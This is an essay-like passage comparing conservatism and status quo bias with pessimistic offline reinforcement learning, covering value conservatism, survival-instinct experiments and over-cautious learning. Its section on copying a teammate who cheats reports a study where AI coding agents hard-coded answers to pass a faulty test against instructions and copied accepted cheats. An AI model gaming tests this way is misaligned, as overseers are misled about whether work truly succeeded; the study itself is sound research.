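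Suppose a museum can make a slightly better bronze statue, but only by melting down a fine one it already owns. Someone who cares only about how much beauty the museum contains should approve of the exchange and would have nothing to regret. G. A. Cohen thought that such a person treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty, to be kept until a better one comes along. If the statue is valuable in itself, he argued, its destruction is a reason for regret even when the total amount of value goes up. He concluded that we are right to favour existing valuable things over somewhat better replacements. He called conservatism "an expensive taste" because it gives up some value to keep valuable things.

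The bias has limits, which Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprinted the essay, puts in symbols. An existing thing *x* should give way to *y* only if

y − x > Δ(x),

where *x* and *y* stand for how good the two things are in themselves, and Δ(x) is the extra weight that *x* has because it exists. If the old statue is worth 10 and the extra weight is 2, the museum should refuse a replacement worth 11 and accept one worth 13. The extra weight doesn't shrink as the museum learns more. It can know exactly what both statues are worth and still refuse.

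An agent that maximised reward under this rule would need an unusual objective. It would have to track which particular things exist, because a reward based on visible features would score a perfect copy the same as the original. It would need some measure of how good each thing is, because the bias favours only what is valuable. It would also need a penalty for losing anything that existed before the choice, which a replacement could not cancel merely by existing. None of these requirements involves uncertainty. Behaviour cloning would not supply them either, because it copies the recorded behaviour even if that behaviour destroys valuable things, such as a museum melting down its statues.

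Anyone building such an agent would face problems that Bader raises for the theory. Suppose every existing statue gets an extra weight of 2, and the museum can replace its statue worth 10 with one worth 11 or one worth 12.5. It should choose the statue worth 12.5. But if it makes the one worth 11 by mistake, that statue then counts for 13, which is more than 12.5, so the museum should keep it instead of correcting the mistake.

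Giving existing things extra weight causes worse problems when the things are bad. If an existing bad thing counts as 2 worse than it is, the agent will replace something worth −10 with something worth −11, then replace that with something worth −12. Each step looks like an improvement, so the agent could continue until the results were dreadful. A designer could restrict the extra weight to good things but would need a reason to. Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status people must respect than to give them extra value. In an algorithm, such a status would be closer to a limit on destruction than to a term in the reward.

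Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, questions the central step of the argument. Even if we should care about valuable things and not just the value in them, it doesn't follow that we should prefer things that already exist. A painter can care about paintings as individual works and still paint over an old one to make another. Nebel also points out that the rule gives the wrong answer when people could restore something they have lost. Suppose scholars own a valuable forgery of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, and could recover the original by destroying the forgery. Under the rule, they have a reason to keep the forgery, because it exists, but no reason to recover the original, which most conservatives would want back.

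Perhaps the best reply to G. A. Cohen is that people who refuse to replace old things are still maximising value. Sass sets out this reply in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* before arguing against it. A thing's history can be part of its value, as with the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Once we count its history, an old statue may be worth more than a new one. If its designer had included history in the reward, an ordinary reward-maximising agent would then keep the old statue.

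Sass answers with an old building and a new one that are equally valuable overall, counting the history of the old one and the convenience of the new one. It may still seem worse to destroy the old building than to go without the new one. If so, our reasons to preserve something can be stronger than its value alone would justify. The maximiser can insist that anyone who feels this way must really think the old building more valuable. Arguments about old buildings may never settle the matter, because the building that already exists is also the one with a history. A better test would be to ask people about two new buildings, one finished yesterday and the other only planned. If they defended whichever one had been built, history could not explain their preference.

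O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, agrees that most of G. A. Cohen's cases fit ordinary theories of value, but offers a purer case. In one imaginary history, a valuable thing has always existed and then vanishes, while in the other it first appears at that moment and lasts forever. Anyone who prefers the second history seems to object to destruction as such, since the thing exists for equally long in both. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, accepts that the case isolates a conservative intuition but doubts that anything so abstract explains why people hold on to what they have.

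Quigley's own explanation is attachment. People give time and attention to the things they live with, and it hurts to lose them. Attachment fades gradually after the thing is gone, which explains why people want to restore what they have recently lost. The explanation also covers things of no special value, such as the old pencil eraser G. A. Cohen was fond of.

Attachment makes human conservatism more like the cautious algorithms, because it usually grows with experience, and a pessimistic agent also favours what it has most experience of. But the two depend on experience in different ways. Reliable reports on a thousand rival cars would remove a pessimist's reason for keeping the old one, while a driver who loved her car could read them all and remain attached to it. Quigley allows that people can also become attached to something they have only imagined in great detail, such as a house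 they have spent years designing. In that case attachment favours something new, which a penalty for lack of experience would not do.

Quigley also argues that attachment is good for people, because someone who always looks for improvements is likely to be less happy than someone who accepts much of what they have. Supporters of the functional view could welcome this, since it gives attachment a function. But much of the benefit comes from not making comparisons. A husband who compared his wife with the alternatives every morning would miss the point of attachment, even if he gave her extra weight because she was already his wife. An agent following G. A. Cohen's rule would make the same kind of weighted comparison.

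These arguments cover only part of what Schwartz means by conservation. An art restorer may cherish old paintings while caring little about religion, social rules or her own safety. A believer may follow a tradition because God commands it, whether or not the tradition is worth cherishing.

### Other people's expectations

Conformity and tradition can also shape people's views about how others should live. In a European survey of more than 35,000 people, those who valued conformity and tradition were less likely to agree that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz suggests that people with these values see departures from traditional family life as threatening. An algorithm's penalty, by contrast, applies only to the agent's own choices.

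Schwartz adds that people who value conformity cooperate to avoid bad outcomes for themselves, whereas people who value benevolence cooperate for more internal reasons. A person who breaks a rule may face disapproval or lose friends or a job. An agent trained on a fixed record faces none of these consequences and belongs to no group. If the people in the record behaved well because their neighbours were watching, a policy cloned from it may also behave well, but it will keep doing so when no neighbours are present, unless the record shows who was there.

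One reply is to consider an agent whose rewards depend on what other agents do. Suppose the traders in a town hold their market on Tuesdays, and all of them know that Saturdays would be better for everyone. A trader who came alone on a Saturday would sell nothing, so each keeps to Tuesday. They have full information, do not fear the unknown and have no attachment to Tuesdays. Each chooses the action with the highest value given what the others do, which is exploitation in the reinforcement learning sense. A custom that survives the full-information test may therefore rest only on exploitation. To find out whether people value it for its own sake, one would also have to ask whether they would keep it if everybody could switch together.

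Known penalties for deviance work in the same way. If breaking a rule brings a gain of 3 and a punishment of 5, a greedy agent obeys. This kind of conformity may be closer to exploitation than security or tradition is, although Schwartz's definition of conformity also includes restraint to avoid upsetting others.

Hoey and MacKinnon (2019), in *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, make a similar connection in BayesAct, a model of social behaviour. An agent in this model has two descriptions of any situation. One is factual, for example that this person is a doctor. The other consists of feelings that members of a culture share, for example that doctors are good and powerful. The agent combines the two, and relies more on the shared feelings when the facts are uncertain, so in effect it falls back on what its group expects.

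Hoey and MacKinnon used a simplified version of the model to imitate Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer because everyone else in the room had given it. The simulated agent starts with the correct answer and a 10 per cent belief that it is wrong. That belief rises to 67 per cent after five others have chosen a different answer, and to 99.5 per cent after ten. The simulation shows that the model can produce conformity, but not that people conform for the same reason. Some of Asch's participants may have known the right answer and kept it to themselves to avoid looking foolish.

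The researchers then observe that exploration and exploitation partly change places in their model. An agent exploits by following the group, while a deviant explores and may find something better for itself. Other agents tend to shun deviants. But if a deviant persuades enough of them, the new behaviour becomes normal, and following it counts as exploitation.

This supports the simple comparison between conservation and exploitation, at least for conformity in a settled group, but not a comparison with political conservatism, despite the paper's title. Hoey and MacKinnon associate conservatives with agents that rely less on shared feelings and more on detailed observation, and that cope better in groups of similar people. They associate liberals with the agents that rely most on shared feelings.

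### Copying a teammate who cheats

If following the group is exploitation, then exploitation is cautious only when the group is. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how far following the group can differ from being cautious in AI agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The agents' instructions were not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore be honest without risk. A cheating agent wrote code that produced whatever answer the faulty test expected.

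Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, in which an automatic check had marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

These agents behaved more like an exploiter, which acts on a single good result, than like a pessimistic agent. With GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, one accepted cheat in the file raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 per cent. A pessimistic agent would heavily penalise an action with only one success behind it, especially when a well-understood alternative was available.

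It is less clear that they were conforming. Vaid considers two explanations, that agents took the label as permission and that they learned a working method from the file. There is evidence for both. When the file recorded that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval mattered. But most agents still copied, which suggests that they mainly needed the method.

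Cheating sometimes rose without a teammate's influence. When agents working alone read one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty team file and no such sentence. In another experiment, an anonymous example of the cheat raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the example to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. However, all 84 agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 72 of 84 when the file presented the same code as their own earlier attempt. This suggests that attributing the cheat to a teammate had some effect, but less than the headline figures imply.

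Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. Three rounds after the first cheat, 12 per cent of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30 per cent in networks without them. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In teams, 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite a warning.

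Of the models Vaid tested, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. That may reflect its training, although Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Copying can be incautious, because an agent can copy what others have done without asking what could go wrong. A teenager who follows friends in jumping off a bridge, for example, is conforming without being cautious. Copying and caution lead to the same behavior when the others are careful or have tested a practice for a long time, which is why the argument from inherited wisdom fits old customs better than new crazes.

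Conformity can also create a conflict between deferring to the people who make the rules and deferring to the people nearby, as when a new employee's colleagues inflate their expenses. In terms of Schwartz's refined theory, the agents that copied a cheat failed to comply with rules, and there is no sign that they were trying to spare their teammates' feelings. Claude Opus 5.5, which ignored its teammate and obeyed the instructions, came closer to what Schwartz calls compliance than they did.

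### Same function, different workings

Supporters of the functional view can accept that an algorithm has no emotions, doesn't love statues and belongs to no community, because they claim only that its caution serves the same function as a person's. This is a good answer to anyone whose only objection is that programs, unlike people, don't have experiences.

This answer is weaker against the objections about full information, replacement and other people, because those concern what an agent would do. If two systems have the same function, they should stop being cautious in roughly the same circumstances. A pessimistic agent gives up the familiar option once it has enough evidence for a better one, but a family that values its fast for its own sake doesn't. A conformist may give up the fast with no new evidence about fasting, after moving to a town where nobody fasts.

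Conservation values and cautious reinforcement learning may also serve different functions. Schwartz derives conformity from the needs for coordination and group survival, whereas a pessimistic penalty protects one learner from its own mistakes. Supporters of the comparison could describe both functions as keeping what has worked, but this would no longer distinguish caution from exploitation, because a greedy agent also keeps what has worked until something else looks better.

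The functional reply also doesn't settle whether experience matters for other reasons. People who were attached to a custom lose something they cared about when it dies out, and others may owe them some consideration for that. Nobody yet has a good reason to think that a policy loses anything when an engineer retrains it to follow a different record. A claim about function can't establish whether that difference is important, because two systems could do the same job even if only one of them could experience a loss.

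## When keeping to past behaviour pays

Staying close to past behaviour is wise only if the past contains something worth repeating. Burke and Hayek thought it usually does, because bad customs tend to die out. Designers of pessimistic algorithms rely on a similar assumption about their recorded data, and theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which pessimism works.

### Three rules with the same worst case

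Xiao and colleagues, whose index covers exploration, greed and caution in one formula, also compared how well these rules do when an agent must make one final choice using only a fixed record. They scored each rule by its regret, which is how far, on average, the chosen option falls short of the best one. Caution might seem certain to do best, since a bonus for novelty is pointless when the agent will never learn from the result.

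They proved that the worst-case guarantee is the same for all three. For any moderate bonus or penalty, or none, the regret is at most

12√(log(k/δ)/n_min),

where k is the number of options, n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried option, and δ is a small number that depends on both. No other rule can guarantee much less, because the best possible guarantee also shrinks with the square root of n_min, apart from a logarithmic factor.

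Suppose the agent knows that option A is worth exactly 0.50 and has tried B 25 times, with enough noise that B's average is typically off by 0.2. A pessimist with a penalty of 0.2 picks B only if B has averaged more than 0.70. It does worst when B is really about 0.23 better than A. It then passes over B 45 per cent of the time, for an average regret of 0.10. An optimist with a bonus of 0.2 does worst when B is about 0.23 worse than A, and its average regret is also 0.10. The greedy rule's worst average regret is only 0.03, but four times as many trials of B would halve all three figures. The worst case therefore gives no reason to prefer caution.

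### What the record has to contain

The rules do perform differently on particular problems. A pessimist does well if the record contains many trials of at least one good option, because it can settle for that option and ignore the rest. An optimist does well if the record contains enough trials of all the bad options to rule them out. A greedy agent needs both conditions to hold.

Suppose a clinic can choose among ten treatments and has used five of them thousands of times. If one of those five is good, the pessimist finds it, while the optimist picks something nearly untested that may be bad. But if those five are the worst of the ten, the pessimist picks the best of them, which is still worse than what the optimist picks.

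Xiao and colleagues calculated how often the pessimist would have the better guarantee if the well-tried options were a random selection. There are 252 ways to choose five treatments out of ten, and the pessimist has the better guarantee in 251 of them. The exception is when the clinic's five usual treatments are the five worst. With two options, one of them well tried, the pessimist has the better guarantee half the time.

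This calculation compares upper limits on regret, and the actual regrets could rank differently. The researchers therefore ran simulations, and the results matched the calculation. With two options, pessimism and optimism each did best half the time. As the number of options grew, the share of cases in which pessimism beat both other rules quickly approached 100 per cent.

The assumption of random coverage is harder to accept. Doctors tend to use treatments that look promising, so a pessimist does even better than the calculation implies. But a country that one family has ruled for centuries has a long record of monarchy and none of anything else, and that record is not a random sample. Its rulers may have blocked alternatives that would have been better for everyone else.

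Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule comes close to the best possible result on every problem. To justify pessimism they needed a further criterion, so they divided the regret on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value if one already knew which option was best. By this measure pessimism is nearly optimal, while greedy and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse.

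Suppose an agent misses the best option and loses 0.2 as a result. If the record contains 10,000 trials of that option, anyone could estimate its value to within about 0.01, so the loss is 20 times the likely error. If the record contains only four trials, the likely error is 0.5, and the same loss is only 0.4 times that. Missing the best option therefore counts as a serious failure if the option is well tested and a minor one if it is barely tested. Burke would probably have accepted this way of scoring mistakes, but a reformer who complains that society has never tried the best arrangement has no reason to accept it.

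The theoretical overview *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) also favours pessimism when records are incomplete. It describes pessimism as encouraging exploitation, meaning staying within the data rather than choosing the highest estimate.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

If a good record matters so much, an agent might do well even with the wrong goal. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this by replacing the rewards in standard records with zeros, with random numbers, or with the true rewards reversed, so that good results counted as bad. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms.

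In one task, a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper had to move forward quickly without falling over. Another task used a running robot called the cheetah, and each attempt lasted 1,000 steps however badly it ran. The table gives results for one of the more pessimistic algorithms, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

| Record | Recorded behaviour | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
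|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random actions | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, partly trained and expert policies | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Agents trained with wrong rewards on data from a partly trained hopper did about twice as well as the policy that had produced the data. They stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for the agent trained with the true reward and 457 in the data.

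Two details of the method make this a little less surprising. Before training agents with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the moments in the data when the robot fell. When they did the same with the true reward, the score rose from 84.8 to 88.1. They also chose the degree of pessimism by testing up to four settings on the real task, so the agents received some information about the true goal. But a choice among four settings can't explain how an agent learned to hop from rewards that were all zero.

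The effect was far from universal. On a two-legged walking task, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward, but only 2.0 with zero rewards, 1.2 with random rewards and 14.5 with reversed rewards.

### The hidden constraint

The agent keeps to past behaviour because it is pessimistic and the record contains behaviour it can continue indefinitely. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of −1. An agent that could experiment would learn to fall over at once, which ends the attempt and stops the losses. For a pessimistic offline agent with a discount factor of 0.99, staying within the record forever is worth −100. If the agent assumes that every step outside the record brings −2, leaving is worth about −200. It therefore stays, even though no recorded step has a positive reward.

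Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained decision process that nobody wrote down:

maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0.

Here r̃ is the recorded reward, right or wrong, and c is 1 for any state and action outside the data support and 0 otherwise. The proof considers all the reward functions that match the record but may be very low elsewhere. Under each of them, a pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as any policy that the record covers. One of these functions gives a large penalty for each unrecorded action, so a policy that does well under it must seldom take such actions. The researchers prove this for several existing algorithms, but not for conservative Q-learning.

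Behaviour cloning lacks this property. A cloned hopper copies recorded actions one at a time, including those that led to a fall. The pessimistic agent looks further ahead and avoids actions that would lead to situations the record doesn't cover.

Staying within the record helps only if the record is favourably biased. Li and colleagues define a record as favourably biased if any policy that stays within the data support and scores well on the wrong reward also scores well on the true one. An expert's record can qualify, since the only way to stay within it is to act like the expert. A poor record can also qualify if failed attempts end early. The random hopper hardly ever moved well, but its attempts ended when it fell, so the longer recordings were the better ones. An agent that tried to stay within them learned to stay up.

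The bias can depend on how researchers record the data. Li and colleagues also used 15 robot-arm tasks, such as inserting a peg, and marked each success as the end of the task. The algorithm treats that ending as a state the agent can stay in forever, whereas a failed attempt stops after 500 steps. On the peg task, cloning succeeded 58 per cent of the time, and the pessimistic agent with reversed rewards succeeded 92 per cent of the time. Without the markers, every attempt would have been 500 steps long, and the bias would generally have disappeared.

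In the cheetah task, bad behaviour lasted as long as good behaviour. The data contained both mediocre and expert running, so the agent could stay within the data by doing either, and only the true reward distinguished them. The hopper task with data from many policies had a similar problem. More varied data can therefore make an agent worse when the reward is wrong, although variety normally helps when the reward is right.

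The same constraint can make an agent safe. The researchers deleted every harmful step from the records of 16 safety tasks and ran ordinary pessimistic algorithms on what was left. The agents stayed within the harm limit in about half the tasks, roughly as often as the best specialised safety algorithm for each task.

### Later tests

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had independently found that zero or constant rewards often worked as well as true ones. They reported that the reward matters when the data are varied or come from several tasks. In one of their tests, the record contained random journeys around a maze but no complete lap. After people had compared pairs of short clips, the agent learned to circle the maze anticlockwise by joining pieces of different journeys. An agent can therefore stay within its record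 and still do something new, just as a cook can invent a dish from familiar ingredients and techniques.

Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *TROFI*. Across 13 datasets, their agents averaged 79 points with the true reward, 47 with cloning, 36 with a constant reward and 24 with random rewards. A constant reward beat cloning on only five datasets, all from the hopper or the two-legged walker, whose attempts end when they fall, and never on the cheetah. That pattern fits Li and colleagues' explanation, but the result on the expert cheetah's record fits it less well, because a constant reward scored 11 there, while Li and colleagues' agents had scored around 90 with wrong rewards. Sestini and colleagues used a different algorithm with a fixed degree of caution, which may have been too low to keep the agent inside the record.

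High scores on these records evidently don't prove that an agent has learned the right goal. For that reason, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses newly collected datasets.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) ask whether agents need the penalty at all. Their first example is a dataset that records only one option, which gives a reward half the time. Under a heavy penalty, the agent chooses that option for all 100 steps of the test, even if the unrecorded alternative is much better. Their own agent averages over many plausible models of the world instead of assuming the worst, and it can adapt during the test. It tries the alternative briefly, losing a little reward if the alternative is worse and gaining a lot if it is better.

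On 33 larger datasets, their agent was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, but on only 3 of the 15 with better behaviour and narrow coverage. Adding a heavy penalty made it significantly worse on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also drops the penalty, on the grounds that pessimism may limit how well agents generalise.

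Ni and colleagues found exceptions on two hopper records, where a penalty raised their agent's score from 54.2 to 105.8 (partly trained) and from 24.5 to 48.2 (random). Both are among the records in which Li and colleagues found that longer attempts were better. Caution can help even when the recorded behaviour is bad, if failure ends an attempt early.

### Customs as survivors

The same idea gives a more exact version of the argument that customs deserve respect because they have survived. A group that prepares its manioc badly or builds weak houses in an earthquake zone may not last long enough to hand down its methods, so the methods that survive are like the hopper's long recordings.

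The argument is much weaker for customs that can last whether or not they are good. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries. The practice crippled women, but it didn't end the families or the society that kept it up, just as the cheetah can run badly for a long time. The custom's long survival was therefore no evidence that it was good.

A custom's survival may also be a poor measure of how good it is. The hopper's designers wanted it to stay upright, so lasting longer was close to their goal. But a custom of punishing dissenters may help a group hold together for generations while making most of its members miserable. When several very different customs have all lasted, we can't tell from their survival which is best.

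Li and colleagues warn that their agents can preserve social prejudices found in the data, and that relabelling the data with new rewards won't easily correct this. Suppose a firm has never promoted a woman to manager. An engineer could attach a high reward to fair promotion, but no recorded decision would earn it, and a pessimistic agent would still avoid promoting a woman because the data contain no example of it. The firm would have to change the data, for instance by adding decisions from fairer firms.

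### The reversal test

Psychologists call it status quo bias when people defend an arrangement merely because it exists. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's *The Reversal Test* (2006) proposes a way to detect this bias. If people object to both raising and lowering some quantity, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people who would oppose a safe way of raising it would also oppose lowering it. They could argue that evolution has already found a good level, that change is disruptive, or that it carries unknown risks. Bostrom and Ord take these arguments seriously but doubt they are enough. Evolution, for instance, favoured reproduction under ancient conditions, which is different from living well under modern ones.

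A pessimistic greenhouse controller with records only at 20 degrees would reject both 18 and 22. Risk can justify both rejections, since the controller has no evidence about either temperature. Li and colleagues' experiment is a harder test because it keeps the record fixed and reverses the rewards. If the hopper agent had kept to recorded behaviour because of its recorded merit, reversing the rewards should have changed what it did. With the partly trained policy's record, the agent scored 91.5 under reversed rewards, higher than with the true reward. With the record of many policies, the reversal cut its score by more than half. So the reward influences which recorded course the agent takes, but has little effect on whether the agent leaves the record.

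Bostrom and Ord have a second test for people who appeal to risk or disruption. In their scenario, a pollutant is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a city prevents the drop with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence. Years later the pollutant disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless people undo the treatment. Few would want to undo it, even if they had once opposed any increase.

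If a fault had warmed the greenhouse to 22 degrees, a gardener with status quo bias might get used to it and object to any cooling. The controller would return the greenhouse to 20, provided nobody had retrained it and it had learned how to lower the temperature. It follows the record it was trained on, which may no longer match current conditions.

Some of these agents therefore behave as if they were defending the past regardless of its merit, but there is little reason to call this a motive. A pessimistic agent's objective does not make keeping to the record a goal. The agent keeps to it because its estimates of everything else are low, and "survival instinct" is a metaphor for this effect. A KL penalty is a partial exception, since it directly penalises a policy for departing from past behaviour. A pessimistic agent is more like a person with status quo bias, who may simply be making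 a mistake, than a traditionalist who wants the custom to continue. It is even less like G. A. Cohen's conservative, who protects existing things only if they are valuable.

The agent would leave the record once it had good evidence of something better outside it, unlike the family that keeps its fast for its own sake. This difference remains even if someone defines a motive as whatever an agent gives up other things for, which would make staying within the record a motive.

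## Whether caution corrects itself

An agent that avoids the unfamiliar seldom collects the evidence that would make it less cautious. Caution that begins as a sensible response to ignorance can therefore keep an agent ignorant, even if it learns as well as possible.

### The fox and the burrows

The biologists Meacham and Bergstrom (2018), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, show this with a fable about a fox. The fox comes across burrows one at a time and either digs or walks away. Digging up a rabbit is worth 1, digging up a badger is worth −1, and walking away is worth 0, since the fox can eat other things. In a good environment, a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, so digging gains 0.5 on average. In a bad environment, three-quarters do, so digging loses 0.5 on average.

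The fox doesn't know which environment it lives in and initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the bad one. It also has a 5 per cent chance of dying between one burrow and the next, which makes later gains count for slightly less.

After each dig, the fox revises its belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Badgers are three times as common in the bad environment, so each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad. Each rabbit divides those odds by three. The table shows these updates for a fox that finds a badger, a rabbit and then two more badgers.

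| Latest find | Odds of bad to good | Belief that environment is bad | Average gain from next dig | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Dig |
| Badger | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | Dig |
| Rabbit | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Dig |
| Badger | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | Dig |
| Badger | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | −0.40 | Stop |

When its belief is 0.75, the fox expects to lose by digging at the next burrow, but it digs anyway because finding a rabbit could lead to a lifetime of profitable digging. At 0.9 the expected loss is larger, and one rabbit would only bring the belief back to 0.75, so the best rule is to stop digging. The fox then learns nothing more about burrows, and its belief stays at 0.9 for the rest of its life.

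Meacham and Bergstrom calculated what happens to a population of foxes that follow this rule. After 20 opportunities to dig, 11.1 per cent of the foxes in the good environment wrongly think it is probably bad. Only 0.2 per cent of those in the bad environment make the opposite mistake.

The larger figure follows from the rule that a fox stops as soon as it has found two more badgers than rabbits. In the good environment, the chance that badgers ever get one ahead is a third, so the chance that they ever get two ahead is a third of a third, or one in nine. More than half of the foxes that wrongly give up do so after finding badgers in their first two burrows, which happens to one fox in 16. But a fox that is too optimistic keeps digging, and in a bad environment it soon finds enough badgers to change its mind.

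These foxes are reasoning soundly. In the bad environment, every fox that lives long enough eventually stops, compared with one in nine in the good environment, so a fox that has stopped is right to be 90 per cent sure that its environment is bad. Meacham and Bergstrom add that a more optimistic rule would reduce the foxes' average payoff.

The best rule also explores more than a greedy one. A greedy fox, which digs unless it expects a loss at the next burrow, would give up once badgers were one ahead, and a third of the foxes in the good environment would end up avoiding burrows needlessly. A pessimistic fox would do worse still. It would never dig, because the first burrow has an expected value of zero and any penalty for uncertainty would make that negative.

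In a second version of the model, the fox can listen at the burrow first. Badgers tend to be noisier than rabbits, but the fox has to learn how much noise means danger. Many foxes still become too cautious. Meacham and Bergstrom suggest that something similar may contribute to excessive anxiety in people. Their everyday example is a man who decides after a few early failures that he can't sing. He avoids singing, so he never discovers that his voice is fine.

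### The hot stove effect

The fox is an example of what Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. Learners repeat what has gone well and drop what has gone badly, so they discover when they have overrated something, because they keep doing it, but not when they have underrated it.

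Denrell and March note that people usually explain resistance to change by traits such as risk aversion, dislike of uncertainty or unwillingness to change. They show that learning from experience can produce the same resistance without any such trait. It creates a bias against risky options, which are more likely to start with a bad result, and against new options that look worse at first than they are. An office might abandon new software after a slow first week and return to the old system, even if no one there was attached to it.

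This makes it harder to infer conservation values from behaviour. Someone who never leaves their home town may value tradition, or may have been put off travel by one miserable trip. In the second case, hearing about other people's good trips might be enough to change their mind. Similarly, if the fox that stopped at 0.9 watched another fox dig up a rabbit in the same area, its belief would fall to 0.75 and it would start digging again.

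The bias can appear even when a learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. Suppose the true average is 0 and the results typically vary by 1 either way. The learner's final estimate, the average of all its results, will be −0.14 on average and negative 59 per cent of the time.

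The reason is that later trials dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two results average +1, ten more trials with an expected value of 0 bring the overall average down to about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and only one more trial follows, the overall average rises only to about −0.67. The bias disappears with enough further trials, so trying an option less often delays the correction, while giving up the option prevents it.

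Denrell also considers learners who use Bayes' rule and so allow for how little evidence they have. Their beliefs are right on average, but most of them still underrate the option. With noisier results (a variance of 5) and options that are equally likely to be good or bad, 57.7 per cent end up believing theirs is bad. The average is still right because the learners who think well of their option have tried it more often and hold more extreme views. So a cautious majority in a group of such learners is no evidence that caution is right.

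### Avoidance after the danger has gone

The fox stays cautious because it stops looking, but people can also stay cautious while the evidence they see improves. Boschet, Scherbaum and Pittig (2022) found this in an experiment with 80 healthy adults, reported in *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*. Half of the participants first saw an orange triangle 12 times and received an unpleasant electric shock about three-quarters of the time. The other half heard a harmless tone instead of receiving a shock.

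Everyone then made 324 choices between two options. The safe option offered 25 cents and never led to the triangle. The other offered between 28 cents and 2.50 euros and carried a stated chance of 0 to 100 per cent of showing the triangle. The researchers gave no more shocks but didn't tell the participants this.

Participants who had received shocks chose the larger reward 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent in the other group. Their avoidance faded slowly. Each combination of reward and risk came up six times, and they chose the larger reward an estimated 54.3 per cent of the time on the first occasion and 71.4 per cent on the sixth.

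Some of this persistence is reasonable. A person who always took the larger reward would have seen the triangle about 135 times without a shock. Even then, the chance of another shock, estimated as a simple average that includes the nine shocks in training, would still be about 6 per cent. Participants who avoided the triangle had less evidence, and one of them chose the safe option every time and so, like the fox, could not learn that the danger had passed.

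The rewards were also hypothetical, and people might get over their fear faster if avoiding the triangle lost them real money. The experiment still shows that caution can fade much more slowly than the danger does. Fear that depends on recent surprise, as in Mahajan and colleagues' model, might fade faster, because an agent that has withdrawn to a predictable place is rarely surprised.

### How conservation values change

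Fear of a triangle isn't a value, so conservation values need a separate test. If they correct for missing evidence, they should rise when the world becomes unfamiliar and fall again as people learn how it works. The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists test this.

*Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) reports on a group of Australians whom the researchers had been following for three years before the pandemic. Conservation values had been stable, but they became more important to participants in April 2020 (2,321 respondents) and were still higher at the end of the year (1,442 respondents). Openness to change fell at first and then recovered. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers say the early rise in conservation values was strongest among people who worried about their health. They call the lasting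 rise surprising, since the virus had hardly spread in Australia.

The rise is consistent with caution that fails to correct itself, but a simpler explanation is that the danger hadn't gone away. At the end of 2020 the virus was still killing people elsewhere, and Australians had no vaccine. A survey of values can't show whether people are cautious because they lack evidence or because they have evidence of a threat.

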